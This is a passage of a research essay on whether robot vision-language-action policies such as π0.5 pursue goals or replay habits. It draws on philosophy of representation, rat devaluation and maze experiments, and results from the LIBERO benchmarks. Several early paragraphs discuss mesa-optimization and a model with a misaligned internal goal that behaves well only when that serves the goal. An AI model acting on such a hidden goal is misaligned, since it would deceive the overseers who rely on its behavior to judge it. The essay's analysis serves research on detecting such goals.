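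However, the calculation assumes that the policy can use in one scene an ability it showed in another. If the network has stored one movement per scene, its movement for the barbecue sauce may not work in a scene with the tomato sauce, and the denominator should be close to zero. So researchers would need to know whether the policy replays movements before they could compute its score. Everitt and colleagues have a related problem with an alternative measure, which counts how many measurements a model takes. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating an output, and the count can't distinguish this from deliberate persistence.

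### Goals as states inside the system

Two systems that always act alike get the same score on any behavioral measure, even if they work differently inside. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider this dangerous because a system with a misaligned internal goal could behave well whenever that served its goal. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid toward a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The key could be a second, weaker goal or a distraction, and the moves alone aren't enough to tell which. So Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the positions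 of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the best-known account of internal goals in AI safety. It describes a trained network that itself searches over possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This objective, called the mesa-objective, can differ from the one the developers trained on, as long as pursuing it also does well in training.

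On this account, a goal is part of what causes behavior. If a network compares plans by whether the tomato sauce reaches the basket, it should find a new plan when someone moves the sauce or blocks the usual path, and changing its internal objective should change what it does. By this standard, the VLA has a wrong goal only if it compares possible movements by their outcomes. π0.5 has no such comparison built in. Each refinement step in its action expert only brings the output closer to commands like the demonstrated ones, so the refinement is not a search. The network could still have learned to search, but showing this would require finding the search inside the network.

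Even an explicit objective may be a poor guide to behavior. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its inner objective is to minimize that estimate. But if it chose among enormous numbers of plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to exploit the classifier's errors with plans nobody would predict from the description "tries to avoid lawsuits", such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

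*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for an action, which do not include a search. A system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment, and it must learn, partly because of this correlation, to produce a certain behavior when in that state. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions, since its visual state for red pellets comes to control the pecking. A VLA probably meets them too. Some internal state correlates with the tomato-sauce scene, and training links that state to the reach because the scene and the reach occur together in the demonstrations.

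Butlin considers these conditions too weak, because AlexNet, a network that only labels photographs, satisfies them too. He also requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. In reinforcement learning, a reward can raise the estimated value of an earlier action that made the reward possible. Supervised learning, which includes behavior cloning, instead corrects each output against a given answer, and the output doesn't affect the next input.

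Butlin applies this to systems trained by supervised learning to copy a goal-directed agent, and concludes that the copies are not agents. The person who steered the robot opened the gripper above the basket to drop the sauce in, but training adjusted the VLA only to match the recorded command. On Butlin's view, a VLA that has learned only in this way has no goal, so it cannot have a wrong one. By his standard, Shah and colleagues' snow-detecting image classifier would have no goal either.

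Butlin accepts that, on this view, two policies with identical weights could differ in whether they have goals, because one learned from rewards and the other from demonstrations. They would make the same movements and pose the same risks, so the distinction is of little use to anyone who cares mainly about what a robot will do. Butlin's argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that the fact that people with goals gave the demonstrations doesn't show that the training process favored a goal in the network.

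Nicholas Shea's account of representation places fewer restrictions on a system's origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes three features that Shea finds in representational systems. They produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and under different conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival has stabilized that outcome. The system also produces the outcome through internal components that have usable relations to the environment, such as carrying information about it. Shea also accepts a function that a designer intended in place of stabilization, so a cloned policy is not ruled out by its history alone. Whether a VLA qualifies then depends largely on robustness. One that delivers the tomato sauce from many starting positions and layouts could qualify,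 while one that succeeds only from a single familiar view is closer to a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, which Shea excludes. Some critics still find Shea's requirements too weak.

### Why a misrepresented goal requires a represented one

The Encyclopedia separates two questions that a theory of representation must answer: what makes a state represent anything at all, and what makes it represent one particular thing. A state can misrepresent only if it already has content that the world can fail to match. For example, the belief that today is sunny is false on a rainy day because it is about the weather, but a stone's warmth on the same day is not an error because it is not about the weather.

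A robot's goal could involve an error in two ways. The network might represent the instruction incorrectly, with the tomato sauce as what the person wants. Or it might represent the instruction correctly while another internal state stands for "tomato sauce in the basket" and selects the movements. The content of that second state differs from what the designers intended, but it isn't false, because a goal is something to bring about. Both errors require a state that stands for an outcome. If the network only turns a familiar image into a familiar series of commands, it has no such state that could be mistaken.

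The robot has still failed in that case, because its designers built it to follow instructions and it didn't. But a system can fail at its function without having a goal. Butlin's example is the heart, which can pump well or badly although it isn't an agent. Similarly, a policy can do the wrong thing without having a wrong goal.

Dretske saw that it can be hard to tell whether an error has occurred inside a system. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. A person holding a bar magnet can lead them upward to their death. The bacteria's magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria die in either case, so their death doesn't show which function the magnets have. The same difficulty arises when someone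 changes the instruction given to a VLA that has always found the right object by recognizing the scene.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope's hospital example is part of a wider dispute about whether goals explain behavior or merely summarize it. They call the first view goal realism, and in the version they attack, one part of an AI stores its goal and a separate part pursues whatever goal is stored there. They instead defend goal reductionism, the view that "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". In their account, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

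Their main argument against the slot is that it would be inefficient. A network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current task, and it would miss the shortcuts that specializing allows. They also argue that reductionism makes goals easier to predict, because training shapes a network to imitate its data. If the data show someone pursuing a goal, a network that imitates them well will seem to pursue a similar one.

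This argument fits VLAs well because behavior cloning is imitation. Every demonstration in the tomato-sauce scene shows a person fetching tomato sauce, so we can explain why the robot does the same without a hidden motive. But across the ten scenes of LIBERO-Object, the demonstrations also show people following the instruction. Belrose and Pope leave open which of several patterns in the data a policy will follow in an unfamiliar situation, such as when the robot gets an instruction it has never encountered in that scene.

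One reply to their essay is that reducing a thing to its parts doesn't make it a mere way of speaking. A nuclear explosion is real even though it consists only of many splitting atoms and fast neutrons. Someone can also reduce goals to internal mechanisms instead of behavior. Another reply is that organisms became highly modular even though evolution shaped them as wholes, without designing separate modules. A third is that in human action, the goal can seem to come before the behavior and explain it, as when a person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there.

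These replies show that a trained network could contain a real goal, but they give little reason to expect one in a policy fine-tuned on ten scenes with one task each, where the cost argument seems strong. LIBERO-Goal is a harder case for the reductionist, because a policy there must do ten different tasks in the same scene depending on its instruction. The instruction works somewhat like the contents of a goal slot, at least for those ten sentences.

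*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue about goal-directed AI, distinguishes systems that work toward one fixed goal in every context from systems whose goal, if any, depends on the context. A VLA that fetches a different target in each LIBERO-Object scene could only be the second kind, unless its single goal is as abstract as completing the task that belongs to the scene. In both cases, realists and reductionists can agree that an arm that follows the tomato sauce to new places behaves differently from one that replays a path. A reductionist can record that difference without saying what causes it.

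### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, such a measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

Some of their examples are only weak evidence against MEG. They imagine MacDermott and colleagues' mouse in a grid with no cheese. All strategies are then equally good at obtaining cheese, so a wandering mouse appears to pursue cheese optimally. But MEG is zero here, as they acknowledge in a footnote, which is sensible for a goal the mouse can't affect.

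Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If a list of conditions describes a goal, we can always add a condition to get a narrower goal that fits the same behavior. A VLA may be after the tomato sauce in the basket, or the tomato sauce in the basket standing upright. MacDermott and colleagues found a version of this problem in a small grid world. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the true one fit its behavior well.

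Looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model had been fine-tuned with feedback on every token or on only one random token per sequence. They treat sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness, by analogy with agents that get rewards in only a few situations. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that such probes depend on how researchers interpret the internal states, and that they too must distinguish a goal from a more specific one.

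*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, accepts that the measures are relative to a set of candidate goals but considers this a minor drawback, since the interpretation is explicit. That seems right for VLAs. Someone has to choose to compare "fetch the tomato sauce" with "go to the old place", but once they have moved the sauce, where the arm goes doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument does count against asking what the policy's goal is without naming any alternatives.

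### The frog's fly and the robot's tomato sauce

A frog will snap at a passing fly, but also at a small pellet that moves the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this to argue that natural selection can't determine what a creature is aiming at. Where small dark moving things are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at such things catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so selection favors both equally.

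The demonstrations in the tomato-sauce scene also fit more than one goal. All 50 are consistent with the intended goal, "fetch what the instruction names", but also with "fetch the tomato sauce", "fetch whatever is in that spot" and "finish this scene's task".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys philosophers' different answers to Fodor. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents whatever had to be present for snapping to do its job in the frog's ancestors. Snapping fed them only when food was there, so the state represents food. Karen Neander holds that the state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake.

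Millikan's approach is hard to apply to the robot because the sauce bottle, its usual place and the familiar scene were all present whenever the network produced the right commands. With Neander's approach, researchers can change the bottle, its place and the background separately and see which change the network responds to. However, Neander developed the theory for perception, so it would tell us what the network detects but not yet what goal it has.

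Such changes also reveal a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. When several goals fit the training data, an observer can't tell from the data which one the network learned, but the network will still do something definite when those goals require different actions. If the arm follows the sauce to a new place, "fetch what stands there" is no longer a good description. The uncertainty about the frog is deeper because it remains even when the behavior is known. Philosophers agree that the frog snaps at pellets as well as flies, but they still disagree about what its visual state means.

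Some uncertainty of the second kind would remain for a robot too. Suppose the arm follows the tomato sauce wherever it goes and ignores every instruction to fetch something else. Its goal might be to fetch tomato sauce, or to fetch a bottle of a certain shape and color, and perhaps nothing in the network determines which. The goal is wrong either way, because neither description matches the instruction. According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Bergman similarly holds that the indeterminacy in the frog's case is mild and resembles ordinary vagueness.

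Indeterminacy is a more serious problem when one of the remaining descriptions involves no goal at all. The arm that returns to the sauce's old place after the sauce has moved is such a case, since it may only be replaying a movement. It is then unclear whether the policy represents any outcome, and describing the outcome more precisely cannot resolve this.

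## Tests that separate a goal from a habit or a replayed movement

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to eat, or it may only have learned to press whenever it is in a box with a lever, without expecting anything to follow. The two rats behave alike until an experimenter changes something that matters to only one of them.

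### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. *Investigating habits*, a review, describes the usual method, which is to follow a meal of the food with lithium chloride to cause nausea. When both groups returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

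The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could not learn from the test itself that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Further tests showed that the control group had acquired an aversion of about the same strength, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that to pass this outcome devaluation test, a rat must know that pressing produces the food and be able to judge the food by its current needs when deciding whether to press. A rat that has only linked the box to the press has no reason to slow down. Rats that pass still press a little, so a habit may account for some of the pressing even when a goal accounts for most of it.

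### What overtraining does

Dickinson and colleagues later found that moderately trained rats pass the test, while extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. The common explanation is that repetition strengthens the link between the box and the press until the box alone sets off the movement. Fine-tuning might affect a VLA in the same way, since it shows the network the same few scenes repeatedly.

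But the effect is less regular than this account suggests, even in rats. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, compared rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training and found that only those trained for 8 days were sensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. Insensitivity appeared much earlier in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where a lever slid into the box at the start of each trial. Those rats were sensitive after one session but soon became insensitive, apparently because the arriving lever was such a conspicuous cue. If any of this work has a parallel in a robot's response to a familiar scene, it is probably the rats' response to that cue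 rather than the effect of repetition.

The overtraining effect has mostly failed to appear in people. De Wit and colleagues knew of one experiment that had found it, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate their fill of one of them. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five similar experiments, including two repeats of Tricomi's, and none showed that longer training produced stronger habits. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students with 33 practice trials per signal were no more prone to keep pressing for the safe wrist than students with two trials.

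Later studies have not found the effect either. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no influence of repetition and raises the possibility that habits take weeks or months to form. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. They also found no evidence of habit formation.

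A failed test doesn't necessarily show a habit. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or may be bad at acting on goals, and the usual tasks can't distinguish the two. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that the devaluation sometimes doesn't work. A participant who still likes a snack will keep working for it, and the experimenter will wrongly record a habit.

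### A turn or a place

Devaluation tests whether an animal acts to get an outcome. Another experiment tests whether the animal has learned a movement or a destination, which is closer to the question about the robot arm.

In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists disagreed about how rats find food in a maze. Clark Hull thought that sights and other sensations along the way trigger a series of learned turns. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn how their surroundings are laid out and use that knowledge to reach the food. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews the experiments that came out of this dispute. In one design, the maze is shaped like a plus sign. During training, the rat starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so it can succeed either by turning right or by heading for the food's location. The experimenter then starts it in the south arm. A rat that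 has learned the turn goes right again, into the east arm, while a rat that has learned the location turns left into the west arm.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats in such a maze with four trials a day. They tested the rats once from the opposite arm on day 8, after 28 training trials, and once more on day 16, after 56. The rats went to the trained place in the first test and made the trained turn in the second.

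Just before the test, the experimenters also injected some rats with lidocaine, an anesthetic, to briefly shut down one of two brain regions. Rats without a working caudate nucleus went to the place on both day 8 and day 16. So the rats still knew where the food was on day 16, although the learned turn normally controlled what they did by then. Rats without a working hippocampus showed no preference on day 8 and made the learned turn on day 16.

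A rat that returns to the west arm of the maze might do so even if it had lost all interest in eating, so the maze test can't show that the rat is seeking the food. Only a devaluation test would reveal whether it is. Similarly, a robot that follows an object around a table may not have the goal of putting it in the basket, because it can follow the object without any state in its network that represents the object in the basket.

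### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen made this behavior famous with *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). If someone takes the egg away while she is rolling it, she keeps drawing her head back as though it were still there. The University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* reports that she does the same if someone replaces the egg with an artificial object. Ethologists came to call such a sequence a fixed action pattern because it runs to the end once the sight of the egg has set it off.

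A goose that continues the movement after the egg is gone might still have been constantly adjusting to the egg's pressure on her bill while it was there. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, shows how this is possible. A person uses a mouse to keep a drifting cursor on a target until the program disconnects the mouse from the cursor. For some time afterward, the person keeps making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target. A simple control model that only corrects errors does the same.

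If someone removes the tomato sauce while a VLA is executing an action chunk, the arm will keep going until the network gets another image, whether the policy is pursuing a goal or replaying a memorized movement. Testers should therefore remove the object before the trial starts or watch the arm over several more chunks.

### Persistence and plasticity

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) write that when a person picks up a glass of water, "what we select voluntarily is a specific purpose, not a specific movement". They argue that some machines are purposeful in a related sense. Unlike a clock, whose movement works toward no final condition, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because the difference between its heading and the target's position controls its course. Engineers call this negative feedback.

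They also describe purposeful behavior in which feedback stops early. A snake striking at a frog can't use feedback from the frog once the strike begins, because the movement ends before the snake's nerves could carry a correction. A VLA falls between the snake and the torpedo. It can't correct a movement in the middle of a chunk, but it can make a correction each time it receives a new image.

Later philosophers looked for outward signs of this kind of control. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace two such signs, persistence and plasticity, to Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to course after a disturbance, as when a torpedo diverted by a pod of whales turns back toward the ship. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same end from different starting points. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, attributed both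 to systems ranging from thermostats to people pursuing goals.

Lee and McShea turn the two signs into measurements. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance a thing moves toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how much longer its path becomes as it starts from farther away, compared with a straight path to the goal. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming toward a chemical and to a person following a source of heat, and found them partly independent. Each measure is a matter of degree, and they do not propose a score above which something has a goal.

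Critics have argued that such criteria are both too broad and too narrow. A ball in a bowl always rolls back to the bottom, yet few people would say it has a goal. Nagel excluded it because it has no internal parts that respond to one another. Israel Scheffler noted that people have had the goal of finding the Holy Grail, even though it sends out no signals that could correct their course.

Both measures also depend on where the observer thinks the goal is, which is the main difficulty in applying them to a VLA. The network receives the robot's joint positions, so it could learn to steer to one stored location from anywhere on the table. The arm would return there after being pushed aside, and would score highly on persistence and plasticity with respect to that location even if the sauce were gone. A tester who pushes the arm but leaves the sauce in its usual place can't tell whether the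 arm is returning to the sauce or to the stored location.

Changing the arm's starting position and moving the sauce in the same trial would help show how a policy guides the arm. Suppose the tester starts the arm 10 centimeters to the left of its usual position and moves the sauce 20 centimeters to the right. A policy that repeats the gripper's recorded shifts will end up 10 centimeters to the left of the sauce's old position. A policy that steers to stored coordinates will end up at the old position, and one that steers by sight will end up at the sauce.

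Engineers and psychologists also define purpose differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the torpedo as a model of purpose, but it would fail a devaluation test because it cannot learn that the ship is no longer worth hitting. Likewise, an arm that responds to a familiar scene by following the tomato sauce everywhere would count as purposeful by their standard but habitual by Adams and Dickinson's.

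### Four hypotheses about the robot

The robot tests below are analogies to these experiments. Rats have needs, and they learned to press because food followed, whereas behavior cloning gives a network neither needs nor rewards. There is also no reason to assume that a VLA contains anything like the two brain systems that Packard and McGaugh separated. Robots are easier to test in one respect, because a policy with fixed weights can repeat the same trial any number of times, while experimenters can test a rat only a few times because it learns from each test.

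Devaluation is the hardest of the tests to transfer to a VLA. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports a simulated version in which an agent learns to press a lever for food with a reward of 1, and the food then becomes poison with a reward of −1. A VLA has no reward to change, so the nearest substitute is a new instruction, which changes the outcome that people want from the robot. This devalues the old outcome only for a policy that takes its goals from its instructions. A policy with the fixed goal of putting the tomato sauce in the basket would keep that goal when asked for barbecue sauce.

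Suppose, then, that a policy fetches the tomato sauce when the instruction names the barbecue sauce. Four hypotheses could explain it:

- **Replay toward fixed coordinates.** The familiar scene triggers a movement to the place where the tomato sauce stood in training.
- **Object-directed habit.** The scene triggers a reach for the tomato sauce, and the camera images guide the arm to wherever the sauce is. The network does not choose the reach because of where the sauce will end up.
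- **Standing wrong goal.** A state in the network stands for the tomato sauce being in the basket, and the network selects whatever movements will bring that about.
- **Instruction understood but overridden.** The network registers that the instruction names the barbecue sauce, but something else controls the arm.

In every row of the table, the instruction names the barbecue sauce in the scene that training paired with the tomato sauce.

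| Test | Replay toward fixed coordinates | Object-directed habit | Standing wrong goal | Instruction understood but overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the instruction | Fetches the tomato sauce | Fetches the tomato sauce | Fetches the tomato sauce | Fetches the tomato sauce |
| Move the tomato sauce to a free spot | Closes the gripper on the empty old place | Follows the tomato sauce | Follows the tomato sauce | Goes to the old place or the tomato sauce, or to the barbecue sauce if the move weakens the override |
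| Remove the tomato sauce | Closes the gripper on the empty old place | Stalls, or reaches for something that looks similar | Searches, or stops | Fetches the barbecue sauce if the sight of the tomato sauce caused the override |
| Swap the tomato sauce with a third item | Picks up the third item | Fetches the tomato sauce | Fetches the tomato sauce | Same possibilities as when the sauce moves |
| Block the usual path but leave another open | Runs into the obstacle | Pushes toward the sauce, unless the demonstrations included detours | Goes around the obstacle or clears it away | Depends on what controls the arm |

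### What the tests leave open

Changing only the instruction shows that the policy isn't following it, but doesn't show which of the four hypotheses is right, because all four predict the same movement.

Moving the sauce distinguishes replay from the two hypotheses on which the arm steers toward the sauce, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Swapping the sauce with another object makes the same distinction, and replay is easier to spot because the gripper picks up a specific wrong object. But if the tester swaps the tomato sauce with the barbecue sauce and asks for the barbecue sauce, a replaying policy will pick up the right bottle by accident, and the simulator will record a success.

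Removing the object is a more ambiguous test than the goose example suggests. A reach to the empty spot could be a crude search, like a person feeling for their keys on the shelf where they usually lie. Moving the sauce to another spot in plain view gives better evidence, since a policy that can find the sauce has no need to look in the old place. Removal is also hard to interpret if the instruction names a similar object. With the usual sauce gone, a policy might deliver the barbecue sauce because it is following the instruction, or because it habitually reaches for the closest match to the missing bottle. The tester can avoid this by naming something that doesn't resemble a bottle.

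Of the five tests, blocking the policy's path best separates a goal from a habit, but mainly when the policy gets around the obstacle. Taking a route that appears in none of its demonstrations is evidence of a goal, although a general tendency to steer around obstacles could produce the same route. A policy that hits the obstacle may have no goal, or it may have one but lack the skill to get around. De Wit and colleagues found the same ambiguity in people who fail the devaluation test.

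A trial that begins with the tomato sauce already in the basket would be closer to feeding a rat until it is full. A policy with the goal of putting the sauce in the basket would have nothing left to do, whereas a habit of reaching for the sauce might lead the arm to grab it again. But staying still wouldn't prove that the policy has a goal. The demonstrations end soon after the sauce lands in the basket, so a policy without any goal could have learned to keep still when it sees the sauce there.

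The tester can reduce most of these ambiguities with two controls. The first is to repeat each altered scene with the original instruction, which asks for the tomato sauce. If the arm still can't fetch the moved sauce, its failure is weak evidence about which instruction it was following. The second is to give the barbecue-sauce instruction in the scene where the policy learned it. Like checking that the devaluation worked, this shows whether the policy can carry out that instruction at all.

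The hypothesis of an overridden instruction remains the hardest to test from outside. It overlaps with the other three, since replay, a habit or a standing goal could each override the instruction. Similarly, the rats' turns on day 16 of Packard and McGaugh's experiment gave no sign that they still knew the place, and this knowledge showed only after an injection silenced the brain region that drove the turn. Removing the tomato sauce or changing the background might sometimes reveal a robot's hidden ability to follow the instruction. If the arm then fetches the barbecue sauce, and would have fetched any other item that the instruction named, the network must have been able to use the instruction. If it still doesn't, the instruction may have had no effect on the network, or the override may have persisted despite the change.

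## What robots do when the instruction, the object or its place changes

Researchers have run most of these tests on VLAs, though rarely all of them on the same policy. In many of the experiments, they fine-tune π0.5 on a narrow set of demonstrations, which makes the results easier to compare.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark (CF stands for "counterfactual") to measure how often a VLA follows a new instruction in a familiar scene. They kept LIBERO's layouts and wrote 50 new tasks that the robot could do there but that rarely or never appear in the fine-tuning data. In some tasks, the target is an object that had only been part of the background, and 15 tasks involve objects that don't appear in the fine-tuning data at all. Each policy had 50 trials per task.

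The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, even if it then does nothing useful with it. The success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. Both are calculated for the instructed task and again for the scene's trained task, to show whether the robot did that task instead. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. X-VLA is smaller than the other three VLAs.

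| Policy | Touches the instructed object | Completes the instructed task | Touches the trained task's object | Completes the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

π0.5 completed the trained task more than four times as often as the instructed one. This doesn't favor any of the four hypotheses, since all of them predict the trained task when only the instruction changes. The grounding rates add something. When π0.5 touched the trained task's object, it completed that task 93% of the time, but when it touched the instructed object, it completed the instructed task only 43% of the time. Some failures therefore came after the arm had found the right object, so a wrong choice of target can't explain all of them.

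To tell whether the instruction drew the gripper to the named object, we also need to know how often the gripper goes there without that instruction. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials on pick-and-place tasks in the LIBERO-Spatial scenes. With the trained instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the trained object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the trained object and the named one, and with no instruction, they mostly returned to the trained object. The new instruction therefore drew some grasps toward the object it named, which fits the hypothesis that π0.5 registers the instruction but something else usually overrides it. OpenVLA-OFT shows little sign of this, since it touched the instructed object in fewer than one trial in twenty.

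The averages also hide large differences between scenes, so a single description such as "ignores language" doesn't fit even one network. X-VLA never completed the instructed task in the LIBERO-Object scenes, but in the longer tasks it completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the trained one in only 9.1%.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) changed one part of the instruction at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original LIBERO tasks. In the same scenes, it succeeded in 29.3% when the instruction named a different object to pick up and in 11.0% when it used location to specify a different one of several identical objects. When the instruction named a new destination, π0.5 failed in all 260 trials. Some of those trials used the LIBERO-Goal scene, where the policy already has to tell several destinations apart. It had apparently learned each instruction as a whole,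 much like an arbitrary label, without learning to recombine the parts. But Hou and Zhao count only successes, so their results don't show whether the robot carried the object to its usual destination or dropped it on the way.

Fang and colleagues found a related pattern on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for the banana first, it often began with the apple, and when they asked for only the apple, it frequently added the banana. This looks like a memorized sequence, but it would also fit a standing goal of having both fruits on the tray, since that goal would still be unmet after the apple and could be achieved in either order.

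### Taking the trained object away

To test whether seeing the usual object caused the failures, Fang and colleagues removed it from the LIBERO-Spatial scenes and repeated the new instructions. The average success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20% to 40%. π0.5 improved from 24.4% to 54.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 1.1% to 14.4%.

A policy that replays a movement toward fixed coordinates would not improve in this way, because it would still close its gripper on the empty spot. The result is consistent with a policy that can follow the instruction but is drawn away by the sight of the usual object. Fang and colleagues describe the trained objects as strong visual attractors.

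Part of the gain may simply be chance, because removing one object leaves fewer to grasp, and a policy that reaches for whatever remains will pick the named object more often. Testers could check this by naming each remaining object in turn and seeing whether the arm's choice changes. The visual attractor also can't fully explain the failures of OpenVLA-OFT, which still failed in more than 85% of trials after the object was removed.

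### Amplifying the instruction's effect

Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction without retraining the policy. At each decision, their method computes two action chunks from the same images, a_cond with the instruction and a_uncond without it. The robot then carries out

a = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

The difference in brackets is the instruction's contribution, and ω scales it. With ω = 1, the formula returns the policy's ordinary output, and a larger ω gives the instruction more weight. ω was set to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

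Suppose the tomato sauce is on the left, the barbecue sauce is on the right, and negative outputs move the gripper left. The policy outputs −1 without an instruction and −0.4 when told to fetch the barbecue sauce, so the instruction shifts the output by 0.6 but the arm still goes left. With ω = 1.5 the output becomes −1 + 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, and with ω = 3 it becomes +0.8, which moves the gripper toward the barbecue sauce. In this example the instruction always shifts the output toward the correct bottle, but the shift is too small to change which bottle the arm reaches unless it is amplified enough.

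The training-free version raised π0.5's grounding rate from 30.8% to 40.5%. The formula gives the network no new information about the task, so the gain must come from differences that the instruction was already making to the network's output. This is evidence that the instruction was overridden, and it shows that the network has some latent ability to find the named object.

The results with guidance show much less latent ability to do the instructed task. π0.5's success on that task rose only from 13.2% to 16.8%, while its success on the trained task fell from 60.9% to 43.5%. For π0, success on the instructed task stayed at 9.6%, while success on the trained task fell from 45.0% to 27.6%. Guidance therefore disrupted the trained behavior far more often than it produced the instructed one. Fang and colleagues found that too large an ω makes movements less accurate, so some of the remaining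 failures may come from the method rather than the policy. They got better results, with π0.5 reaching 46.3% grounding and 21.7% success, by training a second network that never receives instructions and using it for a_uncond.

Their tests on the real arm show the limits of guidance. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and on zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials on the alternatives, and "guidance" here means the version with the second network.

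| Alternative task | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with guidance | Two demonstrations | Two demonstrations, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the left cup | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Pick up the right cup | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Put the cup on the plate | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Without any demonstrations, guidance helped only with the plate. In the other three tasks the policy apparently had nothing useful to amplify, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't create a skill the policy lacks. But two demonstrations raised the number of successes in the basket task from zero to eight. Shah and colleagues use this kind of quick tuning to define capability.

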